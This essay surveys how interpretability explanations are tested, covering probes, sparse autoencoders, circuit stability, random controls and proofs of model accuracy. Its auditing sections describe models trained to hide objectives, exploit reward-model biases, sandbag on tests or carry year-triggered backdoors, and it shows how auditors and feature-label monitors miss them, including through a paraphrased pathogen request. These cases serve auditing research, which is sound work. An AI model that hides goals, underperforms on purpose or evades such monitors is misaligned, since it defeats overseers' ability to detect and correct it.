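Some guarantees are obvious from a model's form. In the arrest score, every item about prior arrests adds points, so for people of the same age, an extra arrest can never lower the score. A verifier might need hours to prove the same thing about a large network, and might not succeed. Developers can also build such a property into larger models, even ones that are otherwise unreadable, for example by allowing only positive weights on every path from a particular input.

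Small models are also easy to test completely. Rudin's three rules depend only on age, sex and the number of prior offences, and they treat every number above three alike. For ages 18 to 90, there are 73 × 2 × 5 = 730 possible cases, so a court could print the prediction for each one. A model with 130 yes-or-no inputs would have about 10^39 possible cases.

A readable model also makes some errors visible before anyone thinks to test for them. Rudin describes a network that learned to use the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, which indicates the type of machine but isn't direct evidence about the patient's body. If the model had been a short list of rules, one of the rules would have included that word. Ordinary tests could easily have missed the problem because the word was a useful clue in the hospitals that supplied the data.

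Rudin suggests that anyone who introduces an opaque model for a high-stakes decision should have to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. This rule seems worth adopting, because buyers could then see how much accuracy, if any, they would gain from the opaque model. No readable model would come close to the medical assistant at answering patients' questions. But the short program that compares each dose with the formulary is readable, and should stay that way.

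## How an explanation of a network's internals is tested

Nobody can read the medical assistant's network the way a judge can read three rules, so researchers try to explain parts of such networks after training. Suppose they report that the assistant takes pregnancy into account when it recommends a dose. This would be useful to a hospital because it would apply to far more questions than anyone could test. But the researchers inferred it from activations, the numbers that the network's units produce for each input, and a convincing interpretation of activations can have little to do with what the network does.

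### What probes, features and circuits measure

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. To build a probe for pregnancy, researchers would collect questions from patients who are pregnant and patients who aren't, and record the activations h at one layer for each question. They would then fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the pregnant patients and negative for the others, and measure the probe's accuracy on new questions.

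A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. If a question includes the word "pregnant", the activations will almost certainly carry some trace of it, and a probe can detect that trace even if no later layer uses it and the assistant recommends the same dose to everyone. The probe may also be detecting something that tends to accompany pregnancy, such as mentions of a midwife, rather than pregnancy itself.

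Barez and colleagues also point out that a complex enough probe can score well by memorising. To check for this, researchers give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, then train the same kind of probe to predict those labels. If the probe gets 95% on the real property and 90% on the random labels, its accuracy on the real property is weak evidence about the network.

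Sparse autoencoders are useful when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so the autoencoder rewrites the activations as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where the directions d are fixed and nearly all the strengths f are zero for any one input. Each direction is a feature, and a language model usually labels it after reading the texts in which it is most active. For example, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, studied a model with a secret habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. One of its features had the label "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications".

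Researchers commonly put the rewritten activations back into the model and measure how much of its ability survives. If the model's loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.2 with the rewritten activations, and rises to 8.0 with the activations removed, the autoencoder has recovered (8.0 − 3.2)/(8.0 − 3.0), or 96%, of the loss. This result sounds better than it is, because a model without its activations is very easy to beat. The measure also doesn't test the labels. To test a label, researchers have to check whether it predicts where the feature is active in new text.

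One of the best-known circuits in language models continues repeated sequences, so given A B C A B, it predicts C. It consists of two attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The earlier head records at each position what came just before, so the position of C carries a record of B. At the second B, the later head locates the position with that record and copies C from it. Researchers usually score a circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it, for instance with averages, and counting how often the output stays the same.

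### A control with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested so many places that some matched by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. In every layer, they took the main directions in which the activations varied and tested whether each one correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some of the correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold, and a probe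 also did better than guessing.

About five in every 100 unrelated directions will pass a 5% threshold by chance, which explains the correlations. The researchers deliberately left out the standard correction, which they expect would remove these results. The probe's success, however, probably isn't luck. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so the average over a sentence contains some information about its words. The probe can then learn from its own training labels that "dull" is more common in bad reviews.

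Researchers can guard against this by running the same analysis on many random copies of the network. If k of B copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

With 20 copies, none of which matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the control can be cheap. The paper applies it with 100 copies to three findings of the kind that researchers often report:

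- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was distinguishable from the random copies.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers did better than the random copies.
- **Geography in a small model called Pythia.** Here the copies kept the model's learned starting vector for each token and randomised only the later layers. The starting vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of named places. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the difference was clear.

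The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim about geography, that the later layers add some structure but much of it was there at the start. The probes provide no evidence that BERT's layers compute sentiment, though this doesn't show that BERT ignores it.

The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

1. Estimation error: the result depends on the particular data, random seed or settings, or lacks a correction for multiple tests.
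2. Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
3. Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
4. Mismatch: the researchers measured one thing and claimed another, for example by reporting that a probe can find a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

The random BERT case involves both estimation error and mismatch. Ordinary statistical care deals with estimation error, and random controls catch much of the mismatch. Neither removes non-identifiability, which is the most fundamental of the four problems according to the paper.

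### When the data or the settings change

If a circuit is a fact about a network, researchers should find roughly the same circuit when they use different examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using three standard tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number found in either, which gives 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections.

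| What changed | Average overlap | Inputs on which circuit and full model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The same examples, redrawn at random with repeats | 0.561 | 44% |
| New examples from the same source | 0.790 | 30% |
| The same examples, reworded | 0.799 | 15% |

If two circuits have 20 connections each and an overlap of 0.561, they share about 14 connections. The rows are not strictly comparable because the researchers did not reword the examples for one of the tasks.

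Changing the settings had a larger effect. In one task, a Llama model had to name a later year than the one in the prompt. The method found a circuit of 28 connections under one combination of settings. Changing how it combined scores across examples, and what it substituted for the original activations, produced a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections but matched the full model about equally well, each disagreeing with it on about a fifth of inputs. A researcher who tried only one combination would have had no reason to suspect the other circuit existed.

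This happens partly because a connection's importance varies from input to input. In GPT-2, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half the mean when computed exactly, and often larger than the mean when computed with the fast approximation that researchers commonly use. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn sets of examples. They tested only one family of methods. Their measure also counts every connection equally, so some circuits may have a stable core even though their other connections change.

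A finding about one network may also not hold for another. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most circuit studies examine a single model, and that autoencoders with different random starting points can learn different features. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared nine training runs of each of four small models. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at very similar times, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the network varied more. It is therefore safer to claim that such models develop these heads early in training than to claim what a particular head in the third layer does.

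### Two routes to the same answer

Instability may come from having too few examples, in which case more data would help. But two different circuits can also both fit perfectly, as a tiny network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows. The network's input, X, is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X.

To test a proposed circuit, a researcher sets every unit outside it to zero and checks whether the output still matches the full network's. In one network, unit A alone reproduces the output perfectly, as do unit B alone and the two together. More data won't help to choose between these three circuits, because they all match the network on every input. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the pair, but it leaves A and B, which are symmetric.

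An intervention does distinguish between the possible circuits. Forcing A to be 1 when X is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0 because A plays no part in it. Forcing B to be 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A, which leaves the circuit with both units.

In this example, the researchers knew which interventions would separate the candidates, but nobody knows this for a large network. The paper argues that redundancy is widespread in neural networks and that the most common interpretability tasks therefore have no unique answer. It cites exhaustive searches that found many incompatible explanations in toy networks, and work showing that when researchers removed one part of a language model, other parts compensated. This evidence makes the argument plausible but doesn't show how often the problem arises in the largest models. The paper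 recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, or at least say that they found one of several.

### Changing the component

Interventions can also show whether a model uses what a probe has found. For a probe with weights w, researchers replace the activations h with

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w,

which removes the part of h that lies along w. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). If the assistant then recommends different doses to pregnant patients, it was probably using the information, unless the edit damaged something else. If the doses stay the same, the result is inconclusive, because the network may hold a second copy, like units A and B.

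Barez and colleagues score a circuit's necessity and sufficiency separately. Suppose a model continues 90% of repeated sequences correctly, 30% when researchers disable the circuit's two heads, and 72% when they disable everything else. The circuit's necessity is 1 − 30/90, or 67%, and its sufficiency is 72/90, or 80%. Both scores matter because a component can be sufficient without being necessary, as in the two-unit network, where A has a sufficiency of 100% and a necessity of zero.

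A third score, specificity, compares the effect on the behaviour in question with the effects on other behaviours. Without it, researchers could mistake general damage for evidence that they had found the parts responsible, since disabling a large enough part of a network will stop almost any behaviour. They should also disable the same number of randomly chosen parts for comparison.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports an unusually clear result from suppressing features in two models. The researchers had trained hidden objectives into the models, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. They found features whose most typical texts named the brand, and suppressing such features cut the measured expression of the objectives from 1.000 to 0.000. But they already knew the objectives and trained a separate autoencoder for each one. The experiment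 therefore shows that the features controlled the behaviour, but not that an auditor without this knowledge would have found them.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Researchers who intervene on a component can still fit their explanation to the results afterwards. Predicting behaviour on new inputs is harder. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. OpenAI's researchers met this standard in one case when they predicted from a sparse model's weights that very long lists would make it close too few brackets.

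In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test. They collected surprising behaviours from models' replies to real users' prompts and other conversations, edited the prompts, and measured whether the behaviour changed. In one case, Google's Gemma misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma misstated the range in 1 of 30.

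They then gave another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, the predicting model could also use one of three tools for reading the target's activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two answered questions about activations or described them in ordinary language. None of the tools improved the predictions. The result held for two target models and for predicting models from three companies, and it didn't change after Claude Fable 5 optimised the prompts and settings overnight.

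The tools changed the predictor's answers, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the detail that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but almost never connected the two. One tool's output explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Probes have a similar weakness, because they show what the activations contain but not what the model does with that information.

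The result doesn't rule out every kind of explanation, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that change activations. A predictor that could change them could come close to running the experiment itself. The baseline was also demanding, because the predictor was a strong language model that had read the whole conversation. That seems fair, since an auditor would have both.

### Five scores instead of one

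Barez and colleagues want researchers to report results on five dimensions, so that they can't publish only the most flattering.

| Dimension | What it asks | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match real effects? | Correlation between a part's score and the change when researchers alter it |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of the loss recovered |
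| Stability | Does the finding survive irrelevant changes? | Agreement between random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance with the parts disabled |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Accuracy in predicting outputs with the explanation, minus accuracy without it |

They acknowledge that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary and that studies with people are slow and expensive. Most of these measures are also limited because they are averages over inputs the researcher chose. An explanation of how the assistant doses antibiotics could score well on all five measures and still miss a backdoor that none of the chosen inputs triggers.

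### Finding what somebody planted

The most demanding test is to plant a mechanism in a model and have other people look for it without telling them what it is. Researchers can then compare the findings with a known right answer, which ordinary interpretability research lacks.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that grade a model's replies during training. They also trained it to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders among other methods. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and failed to find it. This is good evidence that the extra access helps, but it doesn't show how much the model's internals contributed, because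 the successful teams could also search the training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the test many times. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four ways, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if at least one was correct.

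With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It had a second AI write many varied openings and let the model continue them as plain text, without the usual chat format. Tools that used the internals helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly for the models with the stronger training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. In one case, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two of the tools that only sampled the model's text reached 15.

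The agent sometimes had the right evidence but didn't use it. For example, the feature about programming problems pointed towards the fake solutions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. A more capable auditor might do better with the same features.

All 56 models in the benchmark had something to find, so it can't show how often a method wrongly flags a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team had 160 hours of work to identify them. The second team classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on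 average. Probes correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but they also gave false alarms because of odd habits the first team had given the models. The experiment had too few models and only one team of auditors, so it can't establish error rates, but it shows how much harder the task becomes when some of the models are harmless.

Planted behaviours also differ from natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that how well interpretability methods work depends strongly on how researchers trained the behaviour into the model. The benchmark shows this too. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The three tools that failed to help in the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues had all done well in earlier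 tests with planted behaviours.

Auditors should also examine the unmodified model. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that the ordinary Llama 3.3, on which Sheshadri and colleagues built their main set of models, falsely confessed on 4 of 22 audit questions, including one about whether it had a hidden objective. An auditor who had questioned only a modified version might have mistaken such a confession for a real finding.

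Auditors of simpler systems may not need access to the internals. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model audited 32 models that predict patients' outcomes. It could query them but not inspect their internals, and it found the planted flaws in 96% of runs. It also reported many problems that the researchers could not confirm when they checked them against the model, so someone would have to separate the real faults from the rest.

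### Does an explanation have to be complete?

Many researchers would reply that these standards are too strict. Neel Nanda and others argue for what Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, the view that a partial explanation is worth having if it helps people detect or control something important. Supporters of the ambitious alternative answer that only a full account of a network could rule out hidden dangers. The pragmatic position seems right for most present uses, since nobody is close to a full account of a large model.

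Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested a probe on a model with a backdoor that made it misbehave when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They built the probe from the difference in activations between answering "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using any examples of the backdoor. It separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUC above 0.99. Barez and colleagues explain that the activations for the two kinds of input were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The probe may therefore have nothing to do with danger. It still catches this backdoor, but there is little reason to expect that it would catch a subtler one.

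The pragmatic reply replaces a claim about mechanisms with a claim about usefulness, which also needs evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the pragmatic aim but points out that a benchmark of usefulness can produce false discoveries if it lacks a random control and a margin of error. The method also has to beat a simple alternative given the same time and access, on cases not used to develop the method.

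The false-alarm rate matters especially when the problem is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one input in 10,000 is triggered, a million inputs will produce 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. That might be acceptable if another program can check each alarm with little computation, but not if a doctor has to review each one.

To test a pregnancy probe on the medical assistant, a hospital could give two groups of doctors the same replies and the same amount of time to check them, but show only one group the probe's warnings. The probe would be worth having if that group caught more unsafe doses. The hospital should also compare the probe with a program that searches each question for the word "pregnant", which may be hard to outperform.

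## Turning an explanation into a proven guarantee

Anyone who sees that a program adds each number to itself can prove, without running it, that it doubles every number. Likewise, if researchers have explained how a network works, their explanation should make it easier to prove what the network does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this idea to test explanations. They look for compact proofs, which take much less computation than running the network on every input. A good explanation should lead to a compact proof that proves a lot about what the network does.

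The researchers turn the explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and computes a lower limit on its accuracy. They prove that this limit never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever weights the program receives. A mistaken explanation can therefore lead to a weak guarantee but not a false one. As with a Lean proof, the guarantee is valid regardless of where the explanation came from.

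A compact proof covers accuracy over all possible inputs, which is usually closer to what users want to know than local robustness. But it needs a correct answer for every input, and nobody has specified those answers for the medical assistant.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, and four numbers was the longest sequence for which the researchers could still run a transformer on every input.

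Each network has one layer with a single attention head. The head divides its attention among the four numbers and copies them to the output in proportion to the attention each gets. Raising a number by one multiplies its share, relative to the others, by about 3.4, so the largest number gets the most attention. Its share is about 53% even if the other three numbers are all only one smaller. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, through which the last number affects the output without passing through the attention head.

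This explanation lets a proof skip most of the cases. For the input 50, 12, 30, 7, attention produces a weighted average, so if the network is right when 50 and a final 7 appear with only copies of 12 and with only copies of 30, it is also right when 12 and 30 appear together. Gross and colleagues proved that this holds for every one-layer network of this kind. The proof then has to consider at most three different numbers at a time, so the number of cases is on the order of 64³, or 262,144, instead of 64⁴. An even shorter proof considers only two numbers at a time. It groups all third numbers that are well below the largest and assumes the worst case for the group.

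| Method | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, with terms bounded separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are the same in every row, and only the share of their accuracy that the proof can establish differs.

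The last two rows show that knowing a network's structure can improve a proof without making it longer. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two terms. One is y, which ranges from 0 to 10, and the other is always close to −y. Minimising each term separately gives 0 and about −10, so the proven lower bound on the lead is about −10, although the true lead stays near zero. Interval bounds are loose for the same reason. The better proof moves the part that depends on y from one term to the other before minimising, so that it cancels. The researchers knew which terms to combine because they had found which ones barely vary.

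They tried 102 proof strategies: running every input, the proof with three numbers, and 100 variants of the proof with two. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Within one type of proof, networks that matched the explanation more closely had higher bounds, though even in the clearest case the closeness of the match accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the bounds. The bound can therefore serve as a rough measure of how faithful an explanation is.

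### Small errors that add up

An explanation of a trained network always leaves part of it unexplained. Tests of circuits often replace the unexplained parts with averages, but a proof has to assume that they take the worst possible values.

The worst-case error can be much larger than the typical error. Suppose 10,000 unexplained terms each move a network's output by 0.01, either up or down. If the directions are random, the terms mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1. If they all point the same way, the total is 100. A network whose right answer leads by 10 would almost never make a mistake in the random case, but nobody could prove this without showing why the terms don't line up.

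Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention head, whose behaviour depends on the product of several matrices. One direction in that product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole product with that direction causes little error. To shorten the proof further, they tried replacing each matrix with its own main direction before multiplying. The worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying out the full matrices avoids this but requires the computation that the shorter proof was supposed to save.

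They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, the obstacle will be much worse in networks with many layers. One alternative they mention is to give up the worst-case guarantee and estimate how errors typically combine.

### Two explanations of the same network, and then a third

There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Doing one rearrangement after another has the same effect as a single rearrangement, and a network with one hidden layer can learn to output that single rearrangement for all 14,400 pairs. Mathematicians call the set of rearrangements, combined in this way, a group, and they call the operation group multiplication. Two teams trained the same kind of network on this task and disagreed about how the network works.

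Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the networks multiply matrices. A rearrangement can be written as a grid of zeros and ones that records where each card goes, and multiplying the grids for a and b gives the grid for the combined rearrangement. To check a candidate answer c, one can make the combined rearrangement, undo c, and count the cards that are back where they started. If c is right, all five cards are back, and if it is wrong, at most three are. This count is the trace of the resulting grid, which is the sum of its diagonal. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up a slightly smaller version of these matrices for a and b, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each candidate by the trace.

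The researchers had four kinds of evidence for their explanation. Two traces explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores for the 120 possible answers. One was the trace of the smaller matrices, and the other was the trace of matrices that record only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The weights that encode the inputs contained almost nothing except these two kinds of matrix. They could also extract the product of the matrices from the hidden layer. Removing the parts that the explanation relied on destroyed the network's performance, while removing the rest did not reduce it and often improved it.

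Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found that a typical hidden unit tracks a simple fact, such as whether the combined rearrangement moves the first card to fifth place. One rearrangement moves the first card to some place k, and the other moves the card in some place m to fifth, so the combined one moves the first card to fifth place only if k equals m. The unit adds a number that depends on k to a number that depends on m, and the two cancel when k equals m. The unit is inactive in that case, so whenever it is active, the first card has not gone to fifth place. Twenty-five facts of this kind are enough to identify any rearrangement.

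The set of all rearrangements that move the first card to fifth place is an example of a coset. In 228 networks, trained on either five or six cards, Stander and colleagues found that nearly every hidden unit was almost constant on each coset of some subgroup. They thought that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well. They could not replicate the rest. Apart from the even-or-odd rule, they found no matrices in the encoding and no matrix multiplication in the hidden layer.

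They also altered the networks in ways whose effects their account predicted, and the results matched. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later made the same changes to networks that add numbers on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups, so the coset account cannot apply. The table shows the accuracy after each change.

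| Change | Five cards | 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the encodings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one encoding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The effects were nearly the same, so these experiments could not show that the card networks use cosets. The last change also made the networks' errors smaller, which the matrix account did not predict, so it had looked like especially good evidence. Wu and colleagues explain the smaller errors differently. ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and in their account the x/2 parts cancel across the hidden units, so using the absolute value just doubles the signal.

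Their account combines the other two. Each rearrangement of five cards corresponds to a 4 × 4 matrix that only swaps five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space among themselves, and each hidden unit works with a pair of these points. The matrices explain the patterns that Chughtai and colleagues saw, and the swapping of points explains the cosets. The account also explains why networks learn one kind of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another, because the common kind needs 5 points and at least 25 hidden units, while the rare kind needs 10 points and at least 100 hidden units.

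Wu and colleagues then trained 100 networks on the five-card task and turned the new account into a proof of accuracy:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the right answer's lead in the idealised network. Its symmetry makes the lead the same for every pair of rearrangements, so one run replaces 14,400.
3. Bound how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
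4. Count the pairs for which the lead is too large for these differences to overturn.

If the lead is 10 and every real score is within 4 of the idealised one, the right answer can lose at most 4 and a rival can gain at most 4, so the real network must be correct. If the scores can differ by 6, a rival could overtake the right answer, so the pair does not count towards the proven accuracy.

The average proven accuracy was 50.4%, but the bound was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. Some, for instance, lacked hidden units for certain pairs of points. The average bound was 91.7% among the 55 networks without such departures. All 100 networks had the matrix patterns and the cosets, so those earlier observations would not have revealed the difference.

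The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, while running every pair took 2.20 seconds. This modest difference should grow with larger groups, because the time for the proof rises with the square of the number of rearrangements, while the time for running every pair rises with the cube.

A similar proof using cosets could guarantee only 0% accuracy for every network. This does not show that the coset account is false, because its observations are correct and Wu and colleagues accept that their bound may be lower than necessary. They also wrote both proofs, so the comparison depends partly on how well they translated a rival's explanation into a proof. They report no separate bound for the account by Chughtai and colleagues, which does not explain the ReLU step. The fairest conclusion is that both earlier teams described individual hidden units correctly but did not explain how the units produce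 the answer together. Wu and colleagues explained this for about half of the networks.

### Proofs about parts of a language model

Two projects in 2026 tried to prove that part of an explanation of a language model holds for a range of inputs, not just one. This is a more limited goal than proving how accurate the model is.

Ladner and Althoff studied how far a sparse autoencoder can depart from the model it describes. In one of their examples, the most active features for a request about cultivating a pathogen have pathogen-related labels. After someone paraphrases the request with synonyms, the most active features are about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on the labels would let it through.

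To measure such changes in GPT-2, they compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. In the layer that changed most, replacing one word with a synonym left eight or nine of the 20 features in common (an overlap of 0.27). When another model rewrote the whole sentence, only about two remained (0.05). Autoencoders for newer models from Google, Meta and Qwen were more stable, but many of their top features also dropped out.

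An autoencoder that always reported the same harmless features would also be stable, so Ladner and Althoff define a faithfulness gap, δ. This is the largest difference in any single number between the model's activations and the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, over a whole region of activations. A verifier proves an upper limit on δ, and a search for bad cases gives a lower limit. In GPT-2, both limits rise in later layers, so the autoencoders become less faithful there, and the higher upper limit is not due only to the verifier's looseness.

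They then retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer to keep δ small, which reduced the proven limit by about 90%, but only 2 to 3 of the top 20 features provably remained for every input in the region. GPT-2 itself may be the cause, since replacing even one word with a synonym often changes its next-word prediction. If a model's computation changes that easily, a faithful description of it should change too.

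This guarantee assumes that the region contains the activations from every paraphrase, which Ladner and Althoff have not proved. They construct the region separately for each layer, as the smallest convex shape around the activations from a sample of paraphrases. To get a guarantee for the whole model, they would have to show that everything leaving one block of the network falls within the region they assumed for the next. For the sixth layer of GPT-2, their region is still about five times too small. A faithful autoencoder could also lack a feature for some dangerous concept, and an auditor would then never see that concept.

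*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* takes a similar approach to attention heads. Earlier research had given two heads in GPT-2's first layer the same role, which is to attend to a name's first appearance when the name appears a second time. The paper tests both heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name, trying to prove that the word receiving the most attention stays the same when every number in the encoded input changes by up to a fixed amount.

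| Largest change | Head 0.10 | Head 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 100% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 95% | 0% |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% |

The paper calls this difference invisible to anyone who inspects one input at a time, which seems overstated because even without any changes, head 0.1 behaved as its label suggests in only 36 of the 60 sentences, compared with all 60 for head 0.10. But the proof shows that head 0.10 keeps its target throughout the region, which inspection could not have shown.

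The region is very small. A change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the result for head 0.10 does not cover replacing even one word in a sentence. It also covers only where the head attends, not how this affects GPT-2's answer.

In the first layer, the calculation is a proof. For later layers, the method replaces everything before them with a linear approximation and estimates the error from samples, so these certificates are weaker than proofs, like the ones for GPT-2's next word. They also cover fewer cases. In GPT-2's first layer, the method certified 70.2% of cases, close to the 72.7% in which a direct search found no counterexample. In the second layer, it certified 47.9%, while the search found no counterexample in 78.1%. In the second layer of a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the figures were 41.1% and 90.9%, although the permitted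 changes were half as large. Each sample for that model took about 45 minutes.

Frontier models have many more layers than GPT-2, and the layers are much larger. Both methods would have to keep their bounds tight through every layer, even though small errors can again add up.

### Explaining an entire network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit unrelated to ARC Prize, also funded the work on compact proofs. It has since tried to find out how large a network people can explain completely. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied in depth has 432, and ARC has not fully explained it.

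ARC asks for an estimate of the network's accuracy rather than a proof. The estimate has to come from the weights, without running the network on sample inputs. It may be slightly too high or too low, so whoever derives it need not assume that every small error takes its worst value.

The method works well for a network with 10 parameters and lists of two numbers. ARC showed that, in the cases that matter, the network multiplies the two numbers by factors that differ by about one part in 2,048, then compares the results. It therefore goes wrong only when the numbers are nearly equal. The geometry gives an error rate of about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating this rate from samples would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

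ARC also has a stricter test for full understanding, meant to stop people counting a long list of special cases as an explanation. The test measures how many bits of information the explanation takes from the weights, such as one bit for whether a particular weight is positive or negative. The total should be no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the weights. For the 10-parameter network, the total was about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match.

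The 432-parameter network handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that some of its 16 hidden units track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. ARC used this to design a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. But only five of the trained network's hidden units have simple connections, and the errors in ARC's approximate descriptions grow as the units become more complex. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate such a network's accuracy from its weights as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

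Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026) still described networks of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully. The smallest version of GPT-2 has almost 300,000 times as many parameters as the network ARC could not fully explain. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC thinks fully understanding a language model practically requires understanding these networks.

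## The record of overstated interpretability claims

ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters, yet researchers have published explanations of parts of far larger networks for more than a decade. Some of these explanations have held up well, but others proved much weaker than readers believed, and later tests show fairly precisely what went wrong.

### Heat maps that barely depend on the network

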